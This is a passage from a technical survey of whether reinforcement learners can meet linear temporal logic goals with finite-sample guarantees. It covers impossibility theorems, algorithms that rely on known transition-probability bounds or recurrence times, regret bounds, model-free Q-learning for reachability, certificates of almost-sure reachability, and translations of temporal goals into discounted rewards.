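The proof that these words exist uses a deterministic automaton for the formula, of a type that can express all of LTL. Suppose no run of the automaton could pass from an accepting cycle to a rejecting one. Then either the automaton has no reachable accepting cycle, so the formula is always false and therefore finitary, or any run that enters an accepting cycle is certain to satisfy the formula. In both cases the formula is in the guarantee class. So if a formula is outside that class, its automaton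 must have a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting cycle. The labels on the path into the accepting cycle give w_a, the labels around that cycle give w_b, the labels on the path to the rejecting cycle give w_c, and the labels around the rejecting cycle give w_d. The argument for the safety class is the same with accepting and rejecting cycles exchanged.

To add labels to the two worlds, Yang and colleagues replace the junction with a chain of states that carry the labels w_a and w_b in order. At the end of the chain, the agent chooses one of two actions. It then repeats the w_b loop with probability 1 − p, or leaves through the door for that action with probability p. For an uncommittable accepting word, the states behind one door carry the labels w_b forever, so a run through that door satisfies the formula whenever it leaves. The states behind the other door carry w_c and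 then w_d forever, so a run through it violates the formula. A run therefore satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves by the correct door, and the lower bound on N carries over unchanged. The bound applies even to a learner that knows every label and every transition except which door is which.

The theorem rules out a finite-sample guarantee for most everyday specifications. *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives* (Yang, 2025), a doctoral thesis that restates the theorem, lists LTL formulas for eight tasks, such as collecting two passengers by taxi without running out of fuel and scheduling processes fairly. Only one of the formulas is finitary, and it requires a robot arm on an assembly line to drop an item at exactly the second step.

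Yang also proves a more general result that helps explain which LTL formulas are learnable: every objective that is uniformly continuous and computable is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, there is a number of steps such that any two runs that agree for that many steps have scores within that tolerance. Discounted rewards have this property because late rewards hardly count. An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. An LTL formula is therefore uniformly continuous only if a fixed number of steps determines the score, which is the definition of a finitary formula.

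### A concurrent theorem for safety goals

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, which require every state on the run to be safe. They add that the proof can be modified for reachability goals such as F g.

Their definition of PAC learning instead has the learner output a policy after every step, without ever having to stop. It requires that, with high probability, at most N of the policies in this infinite sequence are more than ε from optimal, where N depends only on the size of the MDP, the specification, ε and the required confidence. N need not be polynomial.

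The proof is a counting argument. A robot starts in room A and must stay safe forever. It can stay in room A or go through a one-way door to room B and stay there. In world 1, room A is safe, but the floor of room B gives way with probability p at each step. In world 2, room B is safe and room A has the dangerous floor. For ε below one half, no policy is within ε of optimal in both worlds, because a policy that does well in world 1 must be more likely than not to stay in room A forever, and in world 2 that eventually leads to an accident. The proof also uses a world 0, where both rooms are safe.

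Suppose that an algorithm meets the requirement with 90 per cent confidence. We can choose p small enough that the learner has at least a 90 per cent chance of seeing no accident while it produces its first 2N + 1 policies. In world 1, there is then at least an 80 per cent chance that the learner sees no accident and that at most N of these policies are bad for world 1. A history without accidents is at least as likely in world 0, so a learner there also has at least an 80 per cent chance of producing at most N policies that are bad for world 1. By the same argument, it has at least an 80 per cent chance of producing at most N that are bad for world 2. These two events cannot happen together, because each of the 2N + 1 policies is bad for at least one of the two worlds. Two mutually exclusive events cannot both have a probability of at least 80 per cent, so no such algorithm exists.

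The difference in definitions matters little. A learner that is near-optimal after N samples can keep outputting its final policy, so it outputs at most N bad ones. Conversely, if at most N policies in the whole sequence are bad, a learner can choose one at random from the first N/δ, which adds at most δ to its probability of failure. Yang and colleagues also consider the difference unrelated to the core problem.

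Alur and colleagues show that at least one safety specification is unlearnable for learners that can take steps and reset. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula is unlearnable, even for an algorithm built only for that formula. Their theorem also applies to learners with a generative model, so it is stronger in both the formulas and the learners it covers. Showing that the finitary formulas are exactly the learnable ones requires a result about every non-finitary formula.

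### What existing algorithms do as p falls

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms depend on p as the theorem predicts. They combined five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards with three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA) to make 15 algorithms. They ran each algorithm on the task of reaching the goal in the two-door MDP, using five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. A run counted as a success if the learned policy was within ε = 0.1 of optimal. They repeated each combination until the estimated success rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

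For every p, the success rate rose from near 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. The rise came later for smaller p. Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a success rate of 0.9 "grows exponentially" as p decreases, and that all 15 algorithms behaved similarly. The word "exponentially" probably reflects the spacing of the values of p they tested, each a constant fraction of the one before. By the theorem's formula, the minimum number of samples for that rate grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, from 16 at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

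A second test used a grid where some cells trap the robot forever and each move fails with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The experimenters gave the algorithms up to 90,000 samples, or 150,000 where that was not enough, and reported the same pattern.

The proof rules out better algorithms, which these experiments could not do. The experiments show that the problem appears in an MDP with three states and at ordinary probabilities such as one in a thousand. With 1,000 samples, the two-door task may be easy or hopeless, depending on p, and a user who does not know p cannot tell which.

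### How far the result reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out only an algorithm that works in every MDP. An algorithm may still do well in the MDPs that engineers encounter. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods have been effective in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. A guarantee that relies on such structure requires knowing that the structure is present, and samples alone may not show this.

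Test runs can sometimes show that a policy is close to optimal. If enough runs show that it reaches the goal 99 per cent of the time, no other policy's success probability can be more than 0.01 higher, and the learner can stop. Test runs cannot show this for a goal such as G safe ("always safe"), because no finite run shows that a robot will stay safe forever.

The theorem also does not rule out convergence in the limit. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm converges in this sense for all LTL goals. Palasamudram and colleagues credit Le and colleagues (2024) with the first such algorithm, which translates the goal into long-run average rewards.

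Palasamudram and colleagues give a more direct method for reachability goals, to which other LTL goals can be reduced. At stage k, their algorithm assumes that every non-zero transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ. It then collects enough samples to be within 1/2ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ, provided that the assumption holds. The assumption holds from some stage on, and each stage after that fails with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, by the Borel–Cantelli lemma. There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once 1/2ᵏ is below that gap, any such policy within 1/2ᵏ of optimal must be exactly optimal.

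With probability 1, then, the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some stage on. This is stronger than ordinary convergence, but the user cannot tell when that stage has been reached, because it depends on p_min and the size of the gap. If a door opens on average once in a million tries, the algorithm's guess for p_min first becomes small enough at stage 20. At stage 10 the guess is still about a thousand times too large, and the data may not show this.

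Every physical task has a deadline, because batteries run out and machines wear out, and a specification with a deadline is finitary and PAC-learnable. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that finite-horizon specifications are often sufficient in practice. But the guarantee may require very many samples. The sample bound that Yang and colleagues take from Dann and colleagues contains H³ and H⁴, so a deadline ten times as long multiplies the bound by between 1,000 and 10,000 if the product MDP stays the same size. The product MDP usually grows, because the automaton has to count the steps up to the deadline.

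This is an upper bound for one algorithm, and a better algorithm might need far fewer samples. The two-door example shows how many samples any algorithm must need. If the robot has H steps to reach the goal, the success probabilities of any policy in the two worlds now add up to 1 − (1 − p)ᴴ, the probability that a door opens in time. If this is more than 2ε, no policy is within ε of optimal in both worlds, and the lower bound on N applies as before. With ε = 0.1, a p slightly above 0.223/H meets this condition. With δ = 0.05, the learner then needs about 10 · H samples.

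A worst-case guarantee therefore requires the learner to practise for about ten times as long as the deadline. A task of 100 steps needs about 1,000 samples, which are easy to collect. A robot that has to work for ten years needs about a century of practice in real time, although a fast simulator or a large fleet would shorten the wait.

A shorter deadline requires fewer samples but changes the task. With q = 0.01 and a deadline of 50 steps, the two-corridor robot can reach the goal with probability at most 0.94, compared with 1 if it has unlimited time. Some goals have no natural deadline. For example, "check the system infinitely often" requires nothing within any finite period, so an engineer who wants a guarantee has to replace it with a different requirement, such as a check every hour for the next ten years.

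## Facts about the environment that bring guarantees back

Without imposing a deadline, an engineer can still get a finite-sample guarantee by supplying a fact about the environment that samples alone cannot establish. The impossibility proof relies on doors that open arbitrarily rarely, so it no longer applies if the learner knows a limit on how rare, or how late, an important event can be. Any of several facts is enough, but they differ in how likely anyone is to know them and in how many samples the learner then needs.

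### A lower bound on transition probabilities

Most algorithms of this kind rely on p_min, a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. If the door in the long corridor has stayed shut for 299 tries, any learner can rule out q ≥ 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. A learner that knows p_min = 0.01 can also conclude, with the same confidence, that q is 0, because no smaller positive value is possible.

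A learner has to draw such conclusions about many transitions, so it divides the permitted error probability among them. An action has at most 1/p_min possible next states, since their probabilities add up to 1. The robot's MDP has six state-action pairs and therefore at most 600 transitions. If the learner allows each transition an error probability of 0.05/600, the required number of failures rises from 299 to 935.

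Ashok and colleagues combine this test with interval value iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of each state. The learner first subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency. After n tries of an action, the margin is

c = √(ln(2/δ′) / (2n)),

where δ′ is the error probability allowed for one transition. The subtraction leaves some probability unassigned. The lower bound counts this remainder as failure and the upper bound counts it as success, so the true value lies between them. The learner stops when the two bounds at the initial state differ by less than ε.

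Suppose the robot has taken the short corridor 10,000 times and reached the goal 9,000 times. With δ′ = 0.05/600, the margin is 0.022, so the value of the short corridor lies between 0.878 and 0.922. If the door in the long corridor is permanently shut, the upper bound at the junction stays at 1, because trying the door leads back to the junction, whose upper bound is 1. Knowing p_min allows the learner to treat the junction and the action "long" as an end component after 935 failed tries. It then collapses the component, as a planner would, and lowers the upper bound to that of the best way out, 0.922. The bounds now differ by 0.045, so a learner with ε = 0.05 can stop.

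Brázdil and colleagues (2014) had already found an algorithm with a PAC guarantee based on p_min, but Ashok and colleagues describe it as purely theoretical. Even on some systems with 12 states and no choices to make, it would run for longer than the age of the universe before first updating a value. Ashok and colleagues instead count every observed transition, so each sample keeps improving the estimates, and they often obtained reasonably precise bounds within minutes. Their learner also does not need to know the number of states.

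The bounds can still converge slowly. If q = 0.01, the lower bound for always taking the long corridor is (q − c)/(q + c), which reaches 0.95 only after about 77 million tries. The learner can get the answer much sooner from the transition graph. Once the door has opened and none of 935 tries has led to the trap, the learner can conclude with high confidence that the long corridor succeeds with probability 1. It is therefore faster to use p_min to find the graph first, and to compute bounds only where success is uncertain.

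### The time a run takes to settle

For an unbounded goal, the relevant time is how long a run takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, and Perez and colleagues give the learner this time as an input. Under a fixed memoryless policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, and every run ends up in a set of states that it cannot leave and that can all reach one another. The chain's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some such set twice. The MDP's recurrence time is the largest of these over all memoryless deterministic policies. For the robot with q = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, it is about 300 steps, nearly all spent at the door.

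Fu and Topcu's mixing time is similar but concerns only the optimal policy. The recurrence time also covers other policies, which closes the gap in their guarantee. In the example of the rare exit through action b, T = 1 was a valid mixing time however small the exit's probability p was. The recurrence time is about 3/p for ε = 0.05 because it also covers the policy that always chooses b. A learner that knows the recurrence time therefore knows how long to look for the exit and does not need the transition graph.

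ω-PAC is another descendant of R-MAX and, like Fu and Topcu's algorithm, explores with an optimistic partial model. It treats a state-action pair as known after k samples. It stops when the current policy can reach only known pairs within T steps, and returns that policy.

The required k is ln(2|S||A|/δ) · |S|²T²/(2ε²), rounded up. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is then within 6ε of optimal. For any one policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the model and the environment differ by at most 3ε, of which ε comes from transition errors over T steps and 2ε from runs that have not settled by then. The proof uses this bound twice, once for the optimal policy and once for the returned one, which gives 6ε.

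Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid where a robot has to keep returning to two cells and avoid a trap. The product MDP has 12 states and 4 actions, T is 19, and they chose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, the formula requires k to be about 71 million samples of each state and action to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of optimal. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was exactly optimal. They suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

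An engineer who does not know T can calculate an upper bound on it from p_min:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

In the worst case, a run has to follow one particular path through all |S| states, which it does with probability at least p_min^|S|. The formula takes the number of attempts that makes at least one success likely, doubles it to get two successes, and multiplies by |S| steps per attempt. For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6 × 10¹¹ steps. At a thousand steps per second, one such run takes 19 years, and ω-PAC needs many runs. On the small grid, where the lowest probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the actual recurrence time is 19 steps.

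The bound is very loose there, but some environments do take exponentially long. Suppose a robot has to climb nine steps, succeeds at each with probability 0.1, and falls back to the bottom whenever it fails. It needs 1.1 billion moves on average to reach the top, although no transition probability is below 0.1. Knowing p_min is enough for a PAC guarantee, but the number of samples needed can therefore grow exponentially with the number of states.

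### The length of successful runs

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) base a PAC guarantee for reachability goals on the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target, counting only the runs that reach it. For the robot that always takes the long corridor, this distance is 1/q, or 100 steps if q = 0.01.

Such a fact can replace a deadline because a deadline can be computed from it. If some optimal policy has an expected conditional distance of at most d, then by Markov's inequality at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than d/ε steps. A deadline of H = d/ε therefore lowers the best achievable probability by at most ε and makes the goal finitary and PAC-learnable. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the deadline is 1,000 steps, although 230 would be enough for this robot.

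The distance can be small where p_min is useless. If the floor of the short corridor collapses once in a billion trips, p_min is at most one in a billion, but a successful trip still takes one step. Conversely, the robot on the nine steps has p_min = 0.1 and a distance of 1.1 billion. An engineer who has watched people or older robots do a task may have a fair idea of how long success takes but little idea of the lowest transition probability. However, the distance only describes reaching a target. For a goal such as staying safe forever, a learner must first know where a run can stay safe, and a rare exit can go unnoticed for as long as before.

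### Regret that grows like √K

Majumdar and colleagues use p_min to limit the total performance lost while learning. Their algorithm first handles tasks in which a robot must reach goal states and avoid bad ones. At the start of each episode, it finds all transition functions compatible with the data so far. It picks the one that makes success most likely, together with the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the robot reaches the goal or a deadline passes. If the robot enters a bad state, the learner resets it and the episode continues.

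The deadline changes with each episode. In episode k, it can be the shortest time after which the optimistic model with resets gives at most a 1/√k chance of not having reached the goal. These chances add up to about 2√K over K episodes, so episodes that overrun are rare, and each adds at most 1 to the regret. In the other episodes, regret comes from errors in the estimated probabilities, which shrink as the data grow. Together, these give a regret bound of order √K, up to logarithmic factors.

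For general LTL goals, the learner must know which end components of the product are accepting, so it learns the transition graph in a separate stage. For each state, it first finds a policy that reaches that state with positive probability, using a method based on ω-PAC. It then tries every action there until, given p_min, it has almost certainly seen every possible transition. Majumdar and colleagues' bound on the length of this stage has p_min^|S| in the denominator, so it grows exponentially with the number of states, although they call the stage polynomial. For 10 states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound exceeds 10⁴⁸ steps. The stage runs only once and does not affect how regret grows afterwards.

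The same quantity appears in the regret bound, because the longest deadline is proportional to 1/p_min^|S|. With the same numbers and 10 product states, the largest term of the bound exceeds K until K reaches about 3 × 10²⁰ episodes, so until then the bound is weaker than the trivial bound that regret over K episodes is at most K. Actual performance can be much better. In a grid experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than ω-PAC.

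### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues' staged algorithm, which guesses p_min = 1/2ᵏ at stage k, needs no such fact about the environment and eventually outputs only optimal policies. For the robot with q = 0.01, the proof applies from stage 7 on, when the guess first falls below 0.01. The tolerance at that stage, 1/2⁷, is also far below 0.1, the difference in value between the two corridors.

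Palasamudram and colleagues also bound this difference for MDPs with rational probabilities. If D is the largest common denominator needed for the probabilities of any one action, two memoryless deterministic policies either have equal values or differ by at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

This is because each value is a ratio of two integers, and the denominators cannot be arbitrarily large. For the robot, D is 100 and the bound is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰. An engineer who knew D and used this bound to predict when the policies become optimal would have to wait until stage 98.

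The number of samples in the proof is even further from practice. To be within ε of optimal at a stage with guess p, the learner needs

32 · r² · ln(2/δ′) / (ε² · p^(2r))

samples of each relevant transition, where r is the number of steps after which the remaining chance of success is at most ε/4. For the robot with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, r is 368, and the result has almost 1,500 digits. Much of this is avoidable. The proof multiplies the error by 1/p at every step, but errors in a model only add up from step to step, as in the simulation lemma. Adding them replaces p^(2r) with p², which brings the number down to about 4 × 10¹³.

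Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of runs unusable. Their program instead uses a number that grows only quadratically with k and linearly with the number of states found so far. They tested the program on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policy's success probability settled at or very near the optimum at stage 2 in the median case, and at stage 7 at the latest. On the largest benchmark, with 27,766 states, the learner found an optimal policy after visiting only 3.9 per cent of them.

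At stage 2, the guess for p_min and the tolerance are both still one quarter. Even if the guess were right and the program ran the full number of simulations, the proof would allow the policy to fall 0.25 short of the optimum. The theorem therefore does not explain the early success, which reflects how easy it is to choose well in these benchmarks. A user could not have recognized that success at the time either. On a benchmark about philosophers competing for forks, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds on its value began to close only around stage 16.

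### Convergence without a model

The staged algorithm must store an estimate for every combination of state, action and next state. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) shows that one estimate for each state and action is enough if the MDP has no non-terminal end component, meaning that no policy can stay outside the terminal states forever. The paper's algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning without a discount factor. It fixes the value of goal states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0. After each step, it moves its estimate for the state and action just used towards the best estimate at the next state.

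Ordinary Q-learning converges because discounting shrinks errors by a fixed factor at each exact update. Chang and Bansal replace the discount factor with a property of the MDP. Let T_max be the longest expected time to termination from any state under any policy. If each error is measured relative to its state's expected time to termination, an exact update multiplies the errors by at most 1 − 1/T_max. For the robot with q = 0.01, T_max is 100 and this bound is 0.99. As q falls to 0, T_max grows without limit and the bound approaches 1.

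At q = 0, the method can learn a policy that succeeds with probability 0. Suppose the learner averages its observations, as Quasar does in the experiments, and the first trip down the short corridor succeeds, so its estimate for "short" is 1. If the robot then tries the door for the first time, it returns to a junction whose best estimate is 1, so the estimate for "long" also becomes 1. Later failures in the short corridor lower the estimate for "short" towards 0.9. No later observation can lower the estimate for "long", because the shut door always leads back to a junction whose best estimate is at least as high. The learned policy then tries the door forever.

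Chang and Bansal stress that their guarantee depends on no numerical property of the MDP, and that collapsing end components turns any MDP into one that meets their condition. But collapsing them requires the transition graph, which a learner without a model does not have. Three of their nine benchmarks contained non-terminal end components, which they collapsed before learning began.

In the experiments, Quasar worked far better when it stored each episode and applied the updates backwards from the end. A single successful run then carries the value 1 back to the start. The table compares this version with the staged algorithm on six of the benchmarks. An asterisk marks those that Chang and Bansal collapsed beforehand.

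| Benchmark | States | Best success probability | Samples until the staged policy settled, in the test by Palasamudram and colleagues | Samples until the staged value estimate was within 0.01, in the test by Chang and Bansal | Samples until Quasar's value estimate was within 0.01, in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJ 3 | 7 | 1 | 55 | 28 million | 5 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 1 | 453,868 | 930 million | 7 |
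| Firewire | 623 | 1 | 3.4 million | not in 36 hours | 215 |
| Pacman* | 498 | 0.551 | 10 million | not in 36 hours | 10,000 |
| CSMA* | 1,038 | 0.5 | 569 million | not in 36 hours | 10 million |
| Zeroconf* | 670 | 0.00002 | 11,732 | not in 36 hours | 1 |

Chang and Bansal conclude that Quasar needs orders of magnitude fewer samples. The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because they score the staged algorithm by the midpoint of its value bounds, and those bounds close long after its policy has settled. Quasar's smallest sample counts are also due in large part to the choice of benchmarks. Where the best success probability is 1, one successful run gives the right estimate, but it would give the same estimate if the true value were 0.5. On Zeroconf, the estimate starts at 0, which is already within 0.01 of the true value. Only two of the nine benchmarks, Pacman and CSMA, require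 the learner to estimate a value that is not close to 0 or 1. Quasar still does well on them, but it needs 10,000 and 10 million samples.

### Sublinear regret or convergence

These experiments are relevant to the dispute between Palasamudram's group and Majumdar's. Palasamudram's group objects that sublinear regret allows infinitely many bad policies, while Majumdar's wants to know how good the current policy is so that they can stop learning.

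Quasar is a clear example supporting Majumdar's side. Chang and Bansal prove the same convergence theorem for updates in forward and backward order, so the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. On the Firewire benchmark, the backward version reached an error of 0 after 215 samples, but the forward version still had an error of 1.0, the largest possible, after 280 million.

An engineer can also use a regret bound to decide when to stop learning. If a learner stops after K episodes and picks one of its K policies uniformly at random, the expected shortfall of that policy is exactly R(K)/K. Any bad policies the learner might have produced later do not matter, because nobody will run them. An explicit bound on R(K) therefore limits the policy's expected shortfall after a known number of episodes.

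This argument works only if p_min is known and the product MDP is small enough for the bound to be informative. With 10 states and p_min = 0.1, the wait was 3 × 10²⁰ episodes. Without p_min, nobody can evaluate the bound, and convergence is the strongest guarantee available. Palasamudram's objection is stronger for a system that keeps learning throughout its life, since occasional bad policies would keep causing failures.

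### Checking a finished policy

In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study how to check that a fixed policy reaches its target with probability 1. They look for a ranking supermartingale, which gives every state a non-negative rank that, outside the target, falls on average by at least some fixed positive amount per step. Because the rank cannot fall below zero, a run reaches the target with probability 1. In a finite MDP, such a certificate exists exactly when the policy reaches the target with probability 1 from every state.

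Suppose the example has no short corridor or trap, and the robot keeps trying the door in the long corridor. With q = 0.01, a rank of 100 at the junction and 0 at the goal is a certificate, because one try lowers the average rank from 100 to 99. With q = 0, no certificate exists, because the robot's rank never changes.

A verifier that has only samples cannot check these ranks, which are valid exactly when q is positive. For any fixed number of tries, a small enough q almost always produces the same unbroken run of failures as a shut door (q = 0), so the verifier gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one.

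Learning a certificate from samples is impossible for a similar reason. Akshay and colleagues argue this from an example with three states, where the learner has not yet seen the only transition from a waiting state to the target. But a learner could guess a valid certificate in their example, because ranks of 2, 1 and 0 for the start, the waiting state and the target are valid however rare that transition is. No single guess is valid in both of the following worlds. A robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability. In world 1, the door of room A leads to room B, and the door of room B leads outside. In world 2, the door of room B leads to room A, and the door of room A leads outside. Each door opens with probability p per try. A certificate must rank A above B in world 1 and B above A in world 2, and the learner cannot tell the worlds apart until a door opens.

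With p_min, Akshay and colleagues can learn a certificate for any policy that reaches its target from every state. They estimate the transition probabilities and use the expected time to the target in the estimated model as the rank, which falls by exactly 1 per step on average in that model. If the total error in the probabilities is η and the highest rank is B, the average rank after a step in the real environment is at most Bη higher than in the model, so the certificate remains valid if η < 1/B. Their bound on B grows exponentially with D, the largest number of transitions any state needs to reach the target. For D = 5 and p_min = 0.01, the learner has to reduce η to about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

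They leave open whether exponentially many samples are necessary. A learner with a generative model does not need that many, because the observed transitions and p_min are enough to construct a certificate without estimating any probabilities. Suppose p_min = 0.1, and from every state the learner has seen a chain of at most two transitions to the target. Let the target have rank 0, states one transition away rank 100, and states two transitions away rank 110. From a state two transitions away, the average next rank is at most 0.1 · 100 + 0.9 · 110 = 109. From a state one transition away, it is at most 0.9 · 110 = 99. The rank therefore falls by at least 1 per step on average until the target is reached, whatever the probabilities are and wherever the unseen transitions lead. Longer chains work the same way with larger ranks. For 100 states, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 760 samples per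 state are enough to see the necessary transitions, whatever D is.

Experiments by Akshay and colleagues also suggest that their accuracy requirement is stricter than necessary. The researchers computed certificates for seven MDPs, then slightly changed the transition probabilities to stand in for the real environment. The condition η < 1/B failed in three cases, but the certificate remained valid in all seven. In an MDP with 100 states, B was 10,667 and η was 0.01, far above the limit of 1/B, yet the rank still fell by at least 0.958 per step. These tests show how well certificates tolerate model errors, but not how many samples a learner needs, because the experimenters introduced the errors themselves.

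### Where a trustworthy p_min could come from

Setting p_min too high is dangerous because the learner can stop too early, and its error guarantee no longer holds. If the engineer enters 0.01 and the door opens with probability 0.001, the door has a 39 per cent chance of staying shut for all 935 tries. The learner then treats it as permanently shut, although the chance of this error was supposed to be at most 5 per cent. For a goal that requires staying somewhere forever, the same mistake can reduce the probability of success from 1 to 0.

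Samples can refute a proposed p_min, for example when a transition turns up once in a hundred thousand tries, but they cannot confirm it, because the transitions that would violate it are the least likely to appear. The value has to come from knowledge of how the system works. Ashok and colleagues note that chemists usually know bounds on reaction rates, and that a program can read p_min from a system's description in PRISM's input language without building the state space.

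In the PRISM example, a complete model already exists, and the learner samples only because the state space is too large to analyse. For a physical robot, p_min is much harder to justify. Motors burn out and people leave boxes in corridors, so the lowest non-zero probability is tiny and unknown. An engineer can ignore all events with a probability below some threshold, but this is safe only for a limited time because, by the simulation lemma, the possible loss grows with the number of steps. If the ignored events have a total probability of one in a billion per step, the loss is at most 0.001 over a million steps but can exceed 0.6 over a billion.

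## Translating a temporal goal into rewards without the model

Most RL software maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, and algorithms for that problem have PAC guarantees and well-tested implementations. According to Jothimurugan and colleagues, this is why people who want to learn from a specification often compile it into a reward function and run an existing algorithm. The engineer has to choose the discount factor γ < 1 before learning starts, but the right choice depends on the transition probabilities.

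### How the discount changes the answer

Suppose the two-corridor robot receives a reward of 1 when it enters the goal and nothing otherwise. The short corridor is worth 0.9. The long corridor pays 1 with probability q and otherwise returns the robot to the junction one step later, so its value satisfies V = q + (1 − q) · γ · V, which gives

V = q / (1 − (1 − q)γ).

With q = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 0.50. A learner that maximizes the reward perfectly therefore takes the short corridor, no matter how much data it has, and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 when it could have reached it with probability 1.

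A learner prefers the long corridor only if 1 − γ is below q/(9(1 − q)), which is roughly q/9 when q is small. For q = 0.01, γ must be above about 0.9989, and for q = 0.001, above about 0.9999. A learner with γ = 0.99 makes the wrong choice for every door that opens in fewer than about 8 per cent of tries. No γ below 1 gives the right choice for every positive q.

Letting the reward depend on what happened earlier in the run does not help. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines, which are finite automata that read the run and output a reward at each step. They prove that no reward machine with discounting preserves optimality for reachability. For some sets of states and actions, whatever the machine and discount factor, there are transition probabilities for which a policy that maximizes the reward does not maximize the chance of reaching the goal.

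Their argument still works for the robot if the short corridor's success probability is also unknown. Suppose first that the door never opens and the short corridor always works. The machine must give more total reward for the short corridor than for endless waiting, by some margin. Because of discounting, the rewards after some step t add up to less than half of that margin. Now let the door open with a probability so small that it almost always stays shut for t steps. Waiting still yields less reward than the short corridor, even if the short corridor's success probability drops slightly below 1. But now only the long corridor reaches the goal with probability 1. The argument does not require the machine to be finite, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof covers safety goals.

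Alur and colleagues also allow translations that change the environment, for example by adding states, as long as the learner can simulate the new environment from samples of the old one. They show that if each step in the new environment takes at most one step in the old, no such translation of safety goals into discounted rewards can guarantee that a policy with nearly optimal reward is also nearly optimal for safety. By the simulation lemma, small errors in the transition probabilities have only a small effect on discounted rewards. Such a translation would extend this property to safety goals, which do not have it.

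### Constructions with one unknown parameter

The best-known translations work if a parameter is close enough to 1. They grew out of a failed attempt in 2014 by Sadigh and colleagues, who took rewards directly from a Rabin automaton. Such an automaton accepts a run that uses certain good transitions infinitely often and certain bad ones only finitely often. Their scheme gave a positive reward for good transitions and a negative one for bad transitions. Hahn and colleagues showed that it can miss the optimal policy. They point out that a temporal goal does not depend on how frequently good transitions occur. A policy that is certain to make a good transition every ten steps is better than one that has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never succeeding.

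Hahn and colleagues instead used a Büchi automaton with limited nondeterminism and reduced the goal to reaching a new target state. Each accepting transition ends the run in that state with probability 1 − ζ, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1. A run with only n accepting transitions violates the specification but still reaches the target with probability 1 − ζⁿ, an error that shrinks as ζ approaches 1.

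For F g there is no undeserved credit, because the automaton stays in its accepting state once the robot has reached the goal, so every run has either no accepting transitions or infinitely many. The problem appears with goals such as visiting a checkpoint infinitely often. Suppose the robot can choose between two checkpoints. The entrance to the sturdy one leads to a trap with probability 0.1, but otherwise the robot can return to the checkpoint forever. The fragile one always lets the robot in, but after each visit it closes permanently with probability p. The robot meets the specification with probability 0.9 at the sturdy checkpoint and 0 at the fragile one. After the translation, the sturdy one is still worth 0.9, and the fragile one is worth

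(1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − p)).

With ζ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, this is about 0.91, so the learner chooses the checkpoint where it is certain to fail. It ranks the two correctly only if ζ is above about 0.9911 for p = 0.001, and about 0.9991 for p = 0.0001.

For every finite MDP there is a threshold ζ₀ above which the translation gives an optimal policy, but ζ₀ depends on the transition probabilities. Any ζ works, however, if some policy meets the specification with probability 1, because the policies that do so are exactly those that reach the target with probability 1.

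A ζ close to 1 makes the learner reach the target very late, so it needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition until the run ends. This multiplies the value of every policy by 1/(1 − ζ) and leaves their order unchanged. Giving rewards of 1, ζ, ζ² and so on at successive accepting transitions yields the same expected total without ending the run. The discount then applies only when the robot receives a reward, so waiting does not lower the total. The threshold ζ₀ is still unknown.

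In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) also discount time spent in non-accepting states, because undiscounted Q-learning can fail in end components, as it did at the permanently shut door. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and discount the future by γ_B, while other states give no reward and discount by γ, which is much closer to 1. If both factors approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0, each policy's value tends to its probability of satisfying the specification. Since there are finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, the best policy for the rewards is also best for the specification once γ exceeds a threshold that, again, depends on the transition probabilities.

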